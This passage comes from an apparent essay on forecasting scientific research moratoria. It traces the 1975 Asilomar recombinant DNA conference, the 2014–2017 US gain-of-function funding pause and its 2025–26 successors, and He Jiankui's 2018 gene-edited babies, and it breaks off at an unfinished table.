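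Nobody could evaluate the hazards in four days, but weakened organisms offered a way to meet the letter's other condition for ending the halt, which was a means of stopping the molecules from spreading. Berg later said that the idea "turned people around a lot". A microbiologist might have foreseen the idea, since the geneticist George Church told Grace that people in the field already knew how easy it was to make weakened bacteria. The method worked less well than its supporters hoped, since disabled strains could survive on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, as Church and his colleagues later showed.

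The working group on animal viruses misunderstood its schedule and wrote its two-page report the night before the conference. The group proposed that most experiments resume under existing guidelines for viruses of moderate risk. Only Lewis dissented, asking his colleagues to wait for safer carriers of DNA. A day later the group unanimously endorsed both physical and biological containment for experiments that put DNA from viruses or higher organisms into bacteria.

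On Wednesday Donald Brown presented the third report, on DNA from animals and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. His group put "shotgun" experiments, which use fragments from an organism's whole genome, in its highest class of hazard. Seven months earlier the Berg letter had asked scientists only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to plasmids. Someone who had used the letter to predict how scientists at Asilomar would rank the hazards would have been badly wrong about shotgun experiments.

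Lawyers spoke in the evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that the public and the government would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over laboratory safety. Dworkin recalled that the scientists found points that were elementary to any lawyer "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg considered this session the turning point of the meeting. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on luck, because Dworkin had heard about the conference and asked Berg for a chance to speak.

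The organisers spent that night writing a statement. They planned to present it as their own report to the Academy and avoid a vote because, one of them recalled, "we thought we would be voted down". But on Thursday morning Brenner forced a test of opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed.

The scientists spent the rest of the morning arguing about levels of containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles that the conference adopted: researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and they should match the containment's effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The scientists also agreed that some experiments should not go ahead, so the halt continued for a small class of work.

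As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against it, among them Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later told Fredrickson that they had also voted against it. Anderson voted in favour, but only because he had not had time to think the issues through and did not want to be completely negative. The scientists were probably less convinced than the lopsided vote suggested.

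The day after the Asilomar conference ended, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The decision was strikingly fast, but someone who had followed the arrangements could have expected it, because the Berg letter had requested such a committee and NIH had paid for most of the conference.

### How the forecasts turned out

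Several people at Asilomar predicted in front of witnesses what would happen next, so their forecasts cannot have been improved in later recollection. One was Harold Green, a Washington lawyer who spoke on the first day. The table also includes Lederberg's warning, although he expressed it as a worry and gave no probability.

| Forecast | Source | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government would ultimately decide policy | Green, 24 February | NIH set binding rules for its grant holders, but Congress passed no law | Mostly right |
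| The moratorium would be a moral precedent and a model | Green, 24 February | Others copied the conference, though not always the halt | Partly right |
| Recommendations might harden into legislation | Lederberg, 25 February | No federal law in the United States, but statutory regulation in Britain | Wrong for Congress, right for Britain |
| The public and government bodies would insist on a say | Capron, 26 February | Hearings, bills in Congress and a temporary local ban | Right |
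| Containment rules might relax with experience | Conference statement, June 1975 | No substantial relaxation until the end of 1978 | Right, but slow |

Capron's prediction was the most accurate. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, banned some recombinant DNA research for three months and then extended the ban to six. It also created a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

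Lederberg was closer to being right about Congress than the table suggests. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were "all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Berg remembered a senator calling for a ban on the research soon after admitting he had never got past high school chemistry. Berg came to believe that money had saved the field, because interest in a ban disappeared once Genentech, an early biotechnology company, sold shares to the public.

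Green's forecast about precedent should be judged separately for the conference and the moratorium. People facing a contentious new technology often propose another Asilomar, as Berg complained in an interview with Discover, but they have been less eager to copy the moratorium. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* describes a later Asilomar conference on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and finds no explicit call there for a halt to research. It also treats human reproductive cloning as a "partial Asilomar", because scientists in that field almost universally denounced the practice.

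There was good reason to expect that the rules would relax. The scientists set containment levels high because they knew so little, and Berg recalled that the committee's members privately thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk. If they were right, new evidence would mostly lead to looser rules. The organisers acknowledged in print in June 1975 that many hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they then suspected.

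The timing was harder to predict. An NIH committee drafted permanent guidelines in July 1975, and 48 biologists petitioned against the draft because they thought it substantially lowered safety standards. NIH reviewed several drafts and issued the final guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for the guidelines, dates their first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Someone who had forecast relaxation within a year of Asilomar would have been right about the direction but wrong about the date by nearly three years.

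### Three explanations of compliance

The letter itself suggests fear of harm as the explanation. This fits Curtiss, who thought some of the risks were worse than the committee had said, and Mertz and Berg, who had given up an experiment years before anyone asked the whole field to do so. An observer who believed this fear was widespread would have predicted compliance even where nobody was watching.

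But scientists tended to worry about other people's experiments more than their own. Berg said that everybody wanted to draw a circle around their own work and stamp it as pure, and Watson and Singer noticed the same habit. If fear of harm had been the only restraint, many laboratories would have supported the moratorium in general and made an exception for themselves. Anderson and Watson both came to doubt the danger, yet neither appears to have broken the moratorium, so something other than fear of harm must have held back at least some of the doubters.

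The second candidate is fear of outside regulation. Scientists had recent reason to fear it, since the federal government had banned the funding of research on human fetuses in 1974. At Asilomar, Brenner repeatedly warned that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing, and the lawyers made the threat vivid. Boyer thought the whole meeting was a self-serving attempt to avoid government regulation.

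This fear explains the vote much better than it explains the moratorium. When Dworkin gave his talk on 26 February, laboratories had already been waiting for seven months. In 1974 the same fear could also have given scientists a reason to refuse the moratorium, because stopping work would attract the government's attention. Before the conference, the biologist Irving Crawford called the Berg letter and the coming meeting "an open invitation" to a growing bureaucracy. A forecaster who knew only that biologists dreaded regulation could not have told whether they would refuse or stop work to keep the government away.

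Explaining the restraint by peer pressure allows more definite predictions. Molecular biology was a small field whose members reviewed one another's papers and grants, and Krimsky writes that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who". Scientists should then comply where colleagues can see them, whatever they think of the risk, and a public show of hands should overstate how much they agree. Open dissent should come mainly from people whose reputations are secure.

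The conference looked rather like that. Two of the known opponents, Watson and Lederberg, had Nobel Prizes. Cohen, who had none, later said that scientists with contrary views were afraid to voice them, which he had never seen before on a scientific issue. His testimony is somewhat less reliable because he was on the losing side. Anderson's reluctant vote in favour supports Cohen's account a little, though Anderson gave lack of time as his reason and was not known for timidity.

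Peer pressure therefore probably explains more of the compliance than the other two, with help from the short duration and the narrow list. An insider could have seen all of this in July 1974. It would have justified confidence that the well-known laboratories in America and Europe would comply, but much less confidence about companies or scientists outside the network. Companies later followed the NIH guidelines even though the guidelines did not bind them. Berg thought they feared what their neighbours would do if they were caught ignoring safety rules.

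### Safety or self-protection?

Critics have long argued that Asilomar protected scientists at least as much as it protected the public. Krimsky complained that most participants came from fields that stood to benefit from the research, and that the organisers had excluded deliberate misuse, commercial applications and the engineering of human beings from the discussion. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation may secure scientific autonomy in the short run but has ultimately created distrust.

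Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), written by one of the four non-scientists who took part in the conference, describes a reunion held twenty-five years later. Historians, officials, ethicists and leaders of the original meeting agreed at the reunion that the meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions.

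Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out because they had little time and because the applications that worried people were speculative and far off. They say that scientists gained from being forthright, and that one benefit was the absence of restrictive national legislation. Berg also pointed out that the scientists who raised the alarm had every reason to want to be left alone. He believed that activists would have raised it if the scientists had not, and that the public would then have been much more hostile.

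The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether scientists should have had so much control. People can fear both an epidemic and government regulation. Berg's point about incentives is strong for 1974, when the signatories gave up experiments that nobody was threatening to ban. It is weaker for February 1975, when the lawyers had frightened the participants and agreeing on rules was the quickest way to resume work. An observer who took the self-protection charge seriously would have predicted that the halt would end as soon as scientists had rules their funder would accept, and it ended the day before NIH adopted the rules.

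The distrust was also foreseeable. Berg told Discover that people did not begin comparing the scientists to a fox guarding a chicken coop until eight months later. But on the third day of the conference, Science for the People circulated an open letter signed by several molecular biologists. The signers wrote that their profession could not wisely regulate this research alone, and they asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

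## Was the 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research a surprise?

The 2014 funding pause surprised many of the scientists it affected, although biologists had been arguing publicly about gain-of-function experiments for almost three years. Anyone who followed the argument that summer had good reason to expect some new form of oversight. The decision to withhold money was much harder to foresee, because officials made it in private and the government had seldom restricted research that way. Officials then predicted that the pause would last less than a year, but it lasted more than three.

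### The flu researchers' own pause

The argument began in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. Two teams with US government funding, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to know whether H5N1 might change in the wild and start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered viruses could escape, or that someone could use the published papers as instructions for a weapon.

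Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, first recommended leaving some details out of the two papers. Early in 2012, officials called the board's members to a meeting near Washington to look at new drafts. The director of NIH and Anthony Fauci, whose office had paid for the work, argued for publication, and the board voted to publish both papers.

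In January 2012, flu researchers agreed among themselves to pause experiments of this kind. They meant the pause to be short, but it lasted about a year. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the scientists involved maintained that the research was safe and that they had taken every necessary precaution. They therefore probably didn't stop out of fear of their own viruses.

Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposed the research, says laboratories ended the pause in January 2013. In its timeline, NIH "re-opens funding channels" for such proposals in February and publishes a framework for reviewing them in March. The word "re-opens" implies that NIH had closed funding earlier. That inference rests on a single phrase, but if the phrase is accurate, the field's main funder had withheld money from the same kind of work less than two years before it did so again.

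Kawaoka regarded the matter as settled. In an email quoted by GBH, he wrote that the government had issued new regulations and policies after the voluntary pause, and "I do not know what else is needed." He also had government approval for further H5N1 transmission studies. The critics disagreed. Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reported that a group of scientists and the Foundation for Vaccine Research issued a statement on 18 December 2013 pressing for discussions.

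Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, quantified the critics' case, according to the minutes of an October 2014 meeting (NSABB, 2014). He estimated a 0.2% chance per year that someone in a high-containment laboratory would catch the pathogen under study, and a 5% to 60% chance that a flu-like infection would then spread widely. Multiplied together, these give each laboratory a yearly chance of starting a pandemic of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000. On the milder of his assumptions, the pandemic would infect 24% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% of those infected, or about 17 million. Even the lowest figures therefore imply some 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

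Other virologists thought he had misread the infection records. Daniel Perez, who studied flu at the University of Maryland, told the same meeting that nobody had died from a flu virus released by a laboratory. But Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, said at the meeting that the H1N1 flu of the late 1970s had come from a laboratory. With so few accidents to count, a forecaster could not have predicted the government's decision by judging which side had the better evidence.

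### Accidents at government laboratories

In June 2014, dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped out a dangerous flu virus. The CDC's director told a press conference on 11 July that the incidents raised "serious and troubling questions" and suggested that scientists who handled such pathogens every day might have grown careless.

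These accidents came from failures of routine safety, not from gain-of-function experiments. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist on the NSABB, said in October that they could have happened in any laboratory working with pathogens, and worried that officials were blaming the wrong research. But the accidents weakened the defenders' claim that well-run laboratories could contain dangerous viruses, especially since the CDC itself regulated biosecurity at other laboratories.

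On 14 July, eighteen scientists and other experts calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a statement about experiments that create new strains that might cause a pandemic. They wrote that these experiments "should be curtailed" until someone had made a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer approaches. They suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

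The statement's origins predated the accidents, although it looked like a response to them. Osterholm, who signed it, said that the group had been planning its meeting for weeks and that several members had discussed the issue informally since 2012. His remarks appear in *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, published by the news service of CIDRAP, the research centre he directs. The accidents brought the group much more attention, as did NIH's decision to drop the NSABB's longest-serving members, four of whom had joined the group. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist and one of the four, later told Undark that reporters kept calling during the meeting and that there was a "huge luck element" in the publicity.

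The other side organised within weeks. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, announced on a podcast that he would set up a website for scientists who disagreed. The founders of Scientists for Science said they were confident that researchers could work safely with dangerous pathogens, and argued that accurate risk-benefit analysis is hard because benefits often arrive unexpectedly. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* reported that Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed. Each side's statement eventually attracted hundreds of signatures, so a forecaster who counted names would have learned only that the field was divided.

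### What people expected that summer

The word "curtailed" hid a disagreement. Some people at the Cambridge meeting wanted to ask the government for a moratorium, while others thought this was too hostile to experiments and wanted only a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Casadevall signed the statement, yet in October he told the NSABB that he strongly opposed moratoriums. The virologist Michael Imperiale signed both statements. He and a co-author, who had also signed the Cambridge statement, explain in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) that they were worried about safety but had not supported a moratorium.

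A literal reader would have taken the text as a call for a moratorium, as CIDRAP's reporter did, but knowing the signatories would have made that reading less certain. When Osterholm described the group's priorities in July, he mentioned money and a process in which all sides would together build a tool for comparing risks and benefits. He did not predict a halt or say that the group would lobby for one.

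Among the opponents, Paul Duprex of Boston University came closest to anticipating the pause. In Boston University's *Battling Ebola. It's Our Problem, Too*, he wrote that the founders of Scientists for Science were convinced that "banning certain types of experiments or closing facilities is not rational". People seldom argue against a measure that nobody is considering, so he must have thought a ban at least possible, but he did not predict one.

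Institutions were moving towards more study and review. By the end of July, the American Society for Microbiology had asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider whether the benefits of gain-of-function research justified its current scope. In September the government issued a policy, to take effect a year later, that required universities and other institutions to review research whose results people could misuse. Andrew Hebbeler of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) described the policy as part of a decade-long effort to build such oversight.

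The longer record also gave little reason to expect a pause. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted that federal funding moratoria were "relatively uncommon". Since 2001 the government had responded to fears about the misuse of biology with guidance and case-by-case review, never with a moratorium. CRS published this in November 2014, after the pause, but anyone could have checked these facts in August.

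On 1 October, a careful outsider might have given an 80% chance that the government would take some new step on gain-of-function research within a year. A reasonable estimate for a halt in funding would have been 15%, or perhaps somewhat more for someone who remembered that NIH had apparently closed funding in 2012. These are rough estimates made in hindsight, but the two sides were arguing over whether to conduct an assessment, and the three most recent federal actions (the 2012 rules, the 2013 framework and the September policy) had all set up reviews.

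### The Friday announcement

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government paused new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease in people.

The November list of questions and answers from the U.S. Government set out the limits of the pause. Researchers could go on testing natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. They could also continue computer modelling and work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

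NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. According to CRS, they were spread over at least 14 institutions, and the NIH institute responsible had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013 alone. The pause therefore affected very few laboratories, and an observer of life-science funding as a whole would have had no reason to watch them.

Contractors had to stop, while other scientists received a separate request to pause that was formally voluntary. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) told applicants that the agency would provide no "new or continuation funding" for such work. A grant holder who declined the request could expect trouble getting the next instalment, which helps to explain why some scientists thought they had been ordered to pause.

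*Scientific American*, which carried *Nature*'s report of the announcement, called the White House's move abrupt. Perez told NPR that he "wasn't expecting something like this to happen". Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, one of the world's leading coronavirus researchers, was at his daughter's wedding that weekend. He told NPR that when he opened his email on Monday, he needed ten seconds to realise that the pause would affect most of his laboratory's projects.

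The inclusion of SARS and MERS surprised Baric too. His group was trying to adapt MERS to make mice ill so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines on them, and he said the adaptation made the virus less able to infect human cells. There had been public hints that the pause might cover coronaviruses. In July Osterholm had told CIDRAP that scientists were increasingly interested in doing similar experiments with MERS, and the Cambridge statement was about dangerous viruses "especially but not limited to influenza". But coronavirus researchers had played little part in the debate, and most had no particular reason to read either statement as a warning.

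Even the people who welcomed the pause had not asked for it in this form. Lipsitch told the NSABB that the government had focused on how harmful a virus was when it should have focused on how easily it spread. He called it an overreach that one flu researcher had been ordered to stop monitoring circulating viruses. Thomas Inglesby, another Cambridge signatory, wanted a narrower definition.

Hebbeler told the NSABB that the idea of a pause arose "in the midst of the federal laboratory incidents" and that officials from several agencies then discussed it in a joint group. Those officials may have had around three months' notice, about as long as Berg's committee had in 1974. But Berg's colleagues described their plan at scientific meetings two months before they published it. In 2014, Perez and Baric, who depended on those agencies for their grants, had not heard about the pause beforehand.

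The surprised researchers knew about the accidents and about their critics, but they probably gave too little thought to how the accidents looked to officials, who had approved the research on the assumption that laboratories were safe. Hebbeler said the incidents had raised fundamental questions about this assumption. Kawaoka and Casadevall kept pointing out how carefully flu laboratories worked and how strictly the government regulated them. This was a strong argument until June, but the CDC could have said the same about its own laboratories.

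*Nature*'s reporter offered another explanation, that the White House seemed to be responding to renewed lobbying. Some critics had pressed for a suspension and others for an assessment that would let current research continue. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since people who have wanted a measure for years can suggest it when officials are suddenly looking for one. An outsider who knew about the lobbying should have considered a halt more likely, but would still have had to guess which group of critics officials would listen to.

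### A year that lasted until 2017

According to the announcement, the NSABB would deliver its recommendations in six months, and officials would then need three more to write and publish a policy. Duprex opposed the pause but took some comfort from the "time-restricted process".

The schedule began to slip within five days of the announcement. On 22 October Hebbeler told the NSABB to expect final recommendations in August 2015, ten months after the announcement. If officials then took the planned three months to write the policy, the pause would last until November 2015. Someone listening carefully at that meeting could have worked out that the government would probably miss its own target, though in November 2014 officials still described a process "intended to take 12 months".

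The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months. From then on, a committee of anonymous reviewers in the Department of Health and Human Services had to approve the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

Whether the pause held depends on what counts as gain-of-function research. Baric stopped the experiments that NIH asked him to stop, and Kawaoka said he would comply once he knew which of his projects it covered. NIH also delayed some flu projects that officials later judged to be low-risk. But Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China during the pause. Undark notes that scientists disagree about whether any of the institute's work counts as gain-of-function research. This kind of dispute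 was foreseeable, because Casadevall had complained in the first week that nobody could tell when a researcher should have "reasonably anticipated" a more dangerous virus.

### The deadlines of 2025 and 2026

Later US policy offers a second test of how well anyone can forecast the timing of such measures. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy on risky pathogen research, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities spent the year preparing for it. On 5 May, the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) gives this sequence. The order also required officials to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", and to set out how agencies should suspend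 it in the United States until the new policy was ready.

The Trump administration's decision to restrict the research in 2025 was no surprise. AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025) reports that Trump had described his plans on a podcast the previous October. He also chose critics of the research to run NIH and the health department. An observer in January 2025 could have been more confident of a halt than anyone outside government was in September 2014.

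The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an adviser to NIH until August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason to miss it. The discussions he knew of had been about how much the public would see and whether agencies could get around a ban on national security grounds. Britschgi suggested that the officials in charge might have been busy with other things.

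That September, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had signed the Cambridge statement in 2014, thought it "very possible" that the policy would restrict only research in China and other countries of concern. OSTP approved the policy on 20 July 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), and the White House released it on 28 July. Ebright had been too pessimistic, because the policy prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States as well as abroad.

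| What officials announced | When | Date they gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the funding pause | October 2014 | Before mid-October 2015 | Pause ended in December 2017 |
| Start of the Biden administration's policy | May 2024 | 6 May 2025 | Executive order displaced it on 5 May 2025 |
| Replacement policy under Executive Order 14292 | May 2025 | 2 September 2025 | Released on 28 July 2026 |

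The 2014 pause lasted a little over three times as long as officials had planned, and the 2025 policy took nearly four times as long as planned. A forecaster in May 2025 who used the earlier delay as a guide and tripled the time allowed for the new policy would have expected it around the end of April 2026. That estimate would have been three months too early, compared with almost eleven months for the official deadline, although one earlier case is weak support for a rule.

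By the definitions used here, the 2026 policy is a ban rather than a moratorium, because it has no condition for ending. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, research counts as dangerous if it could have significant negative consequences for society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating one that no longer exists. Scientists and their institutions must attest that a project does not meet this definition, and a new independent board will review doubtful cases for all federal agencies. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

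The policy's release did not end the suspension that the executive order had started. Projects that NIH had flagged in 2025 would stay paused until agencies published guidance, due within 120 days, and set up the review board, due within 90, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* put implementation in mid-November 2026. Judging by the previous twelve years, it was unlikely to happen sooner.

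The objections were easier to predict than the dates. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared the vague wording would cause confusion. Casadevall had said much the same about the wording in 2014.

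### Are funders harder to predict than peers?

Outsiders usually find it harder to foresee when a funder will act than when a norm among scientists will change. A norm changes when many people revise their opinions of what colleagues should do, which they can hardly do without talking, writing to journals or signing statements. A funder can act after a few officials agree in a closed meeting. Virologists disagreed about gain-of-function research as much on 18 October 2014, the day after the pause was announced, as they had on the 16th, so even a perfect survey of their opinions would not have revealed that a pause was coming.

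The 2025 order is a partial exception, because elected politicians often announce what they intend to do. When a candidate has promised to stop a line of research, an observer can forecast a halt from the election result without knowing what scientists think. Nobody had made such a promise before the 2014 pause. It is probably a mistake to treat funders as one class, because a decision that begins in a campaign gives much more public warning than one that begins among officials after an accident.

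Compliance is easier to predict when the funder decides. Baric believed his mouse experiments made MERS safer, but he stopped them anyway. "Ultimately we are responsive to the public," he said. To predict this, a forecaster needed to know who funded his laboratory, and his opinion of the risk hardly mattered. In 1974 a forecaster had to judge how much scientists cared about one another's good opinion, which is much harder to find out. But a funder can only impose a pause on work it funds, so in 2014 the government could only encourage laboratories with other sources of support to join in.

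The hardest part of a funder's halt to forecast is when the funder will decide to end it. The scientists who voted at Asilomar were themselves waiting to go back to work, and they met on the date they had planned. The flu researchers of 2012 took longer than they had intended, but they also decided for themselves when to resume. After October 2014, the decision to end the pause belonged to officials, who lost little by waiting compared with the scientists whose work was on hold. Missing a deadline left the risky experiments stopped, which was the safe outcome for an official who might be blamed for an accident.

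A funding pause can also change how scientists behave after it ends, which makes it hard to tell how the pause affected their norms. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher at Emory University, told Undark that virologists now avoid experiments that may matter for public health. Her colleague Anice Lowen described "soft and unpredictable" shifts in what funders and reviewers expect. Lakdawala held back because she did not want to hire a lawyer or get a call from the FBI, as she had in 2017 after university safety officers confiscated a shipment of weakened viruses. This caution looks like a norm of self-restraint from outside, but she did not say the experiments were wrong, and she might well do them if the threat went away.

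## Could the 2018 germline editing breach and the response to it have been foreseen?

By 2017, anyone who followed gene editing could have guessed that somebody would soon try to make a baby from an edited embryo. By April 2018, several scientists knew that He Jiankui had achieved a pregnancy. The outcry after his announcement that November was close to certain. A call for a moratorium was also likely, because scientists had made similar calls in 2015. But there was little reason to expect governments to adopt one, since the science academies leading the debate had passed up three chances to ask for it.

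### "Unless and until"

CRISPR, the editing method that Jennifer Doudna's laboratory helped introduce in 2012, is cheap and simple enough for a fertility clinic to use. By early 2015, rumours circulated that researchers had edited human embryos and that journals were considering their papers.

Two groups of scientists responded within a week of each other. On 12 March, Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported that Edward Lanphier and four co-authors wanted scientists to stop editing human embryos, even for research. Lanphier ran a company that developed gene-editing treatments whose changes patients do not pass on to their children. His group feared that a public outcry over embryo editing would hold back such treatments.

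A week later, in *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues (2015) made a narrower request. They supported laboratory research but asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of germline editing, even in countries with lax rules, while scientific and governmental organisations discussed its implications. Berg and Baltimore had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, but their new paper did not use the word "moratorium".

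The narrower request prevailed. Chinese teams published experiments on human embryos in April 2015 and April 2016. The second team was trying to make embryos resistant to HIV, and He Jiankui later had the same aim.

In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington published a statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*. It said that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It added that no proposed use yet met these conditions and that the question should be revisited regularly. According to the German Ethics Council's *Germline intervention in the human embryo* (September 2017), some people had expected the organisers to announce a moratorium.

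From then on, the norm was that nobody should make an edited baby yet. The first condition would look easier to meet as the technology improved. Nobody had explained how to tell when the second condition was met, so an observer could have expected pressure to drop that condition.

In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of germline editing could be permissible in future for serious conditions (*With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed for Serious Conditions*, 2017). Its criteria included convincing evidence that the gene caused or strongly predisposed people to a serious disease, and the absence of reasonable alternatives. The committee said germline editing was not ready for trials in people, but that "caution does not mean prohibition".

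Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had helped organise the 2015 summit, objected within days. In *Human germline genome editing* (2017), she complained that the committee had discarded societal consensus "with nary a word". The Center for Genetics and Society called the report a green light in *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*. The German Ethics Council described a subtle shift from "not allowed as long as" the risks were unclear to "allowed if" scientists could assess them more reliably.

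The critics correctly saw a change, but "green light" overstates it. The committee still opposed starting a trial in 2017, but it changed whose approval a later trial would need. In 2015 a doubtful public could in principle have blocked germline editing indefinitely, whereas the 2017 criteria required only the public's continuing input.

Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, classified 61 statements on germline editing that organisations and expert groups had issued since 2015. About 65% opposed it for the time being, though some of these were open to it later. Her table shows that seven of the 20 statements from 2015 supported a moratorium, compared with two of the 16 from 2016 and none of the 25 from 2017 and early 2018. These counts may exaggerate the decline in support, because an organisation that had asked for a moratorium in 2015 had no need to ask again.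 Even so, an observer in the summer of 2018 would have found wide agreement that nobody should make an edited baby yet, but very little recent support for a moratorium.

### Somebody, somewhere, by 2020

The best early warning came from Tetsuya Ishii, a bioethicist at Hokkaido University. His review of 39 countries found that 29 had laws or guidelines against germline editing. In March 2015 he told Scientific American that he was worried about China, which prohibited the practice but had failed to enforce similar rules against sex selection and unauthorised stem-cell clinics. He did not single out China, as he was also worried about the United States, but his reasoning about China held up well.

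Earlier cases gave similar grounds for concern. The Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports that in 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two women in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. In 2016 the fertility doctor John Zhang revealed that he had used DNA from three people to create a baby, and had gone to Mexico because the United States did not allow the procedure. These cases show that a determined doctor could get round a national rule by travelling, but they do not give a base rate, since nobody counts the doctors who were tempted and held back.

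At least one group estimated the risk in advance. In March 2016 the forecasting website Metaculus opened *By 2020, will an implanted human embryo* (2016), which asked whether a woman would give birth to a gene-edited baby before 2020. The combined prediction of 525 forecasters was 30%. The question closed on 1 October 2018, eight weeks before the news broke. If forecasters still thought 30% was about right by then, they were taking the possibility seriously, because a birth before 2020 required a pregnancy to begin by about the spring of 2019.

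Expert opinion moved in the same direction. At the German Ethics Council's conference in June 2016, most speakers thought clinical use was still far away. In August 2017, an American-led team reported much better results in correcting a gene for heart disease in embryos. A month later, the Council wrote that people were now speculating more about when the first edited human would be born than about whether it would happen.

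Nobody outside He Jiankui's circle could reasonably have identified him in advance, partly because he had urged caution in public. Early in 2017 he spoke at a small meeting in Berkeley, California, organised by Doudna and the Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut. He described editing CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells, in mice, monkeys and discarded human embryos. He said that creating gene-edited humans before scientists had solved the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to create gene-edited humans himself.

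According to *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019), He Jiankui predicted at a Cold Spring Harbor conference in July 2017 that germline editing would happen in the near future, and he urged his colleagues to go slowly. He did not mention that he had already begun enrolling couples. Doudna told Cohen that she had "no inkling" of his plans and that he had published little or nothing in the field. Anyone who took his talks at face value would have thought him less likely than most to break the norm.

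### The people He Jiankui told

He Jiankui met the first two couples on 10 June 2017 in Shenzhen, and six more later joined the trial. The husbands had HIV. Standard treatment of their sperm already prevented infection at conception, so the editing was meant to protect the children from infection later in life. The first attempt to transfer an edited embryo failed. By April 2018 one woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twins that October.

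Ryan Ferrell, a publicist whom He Jiankui hired, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on. The table covers six whose accounts or emails journalists have reported.

| Person | What they knew | What they did |
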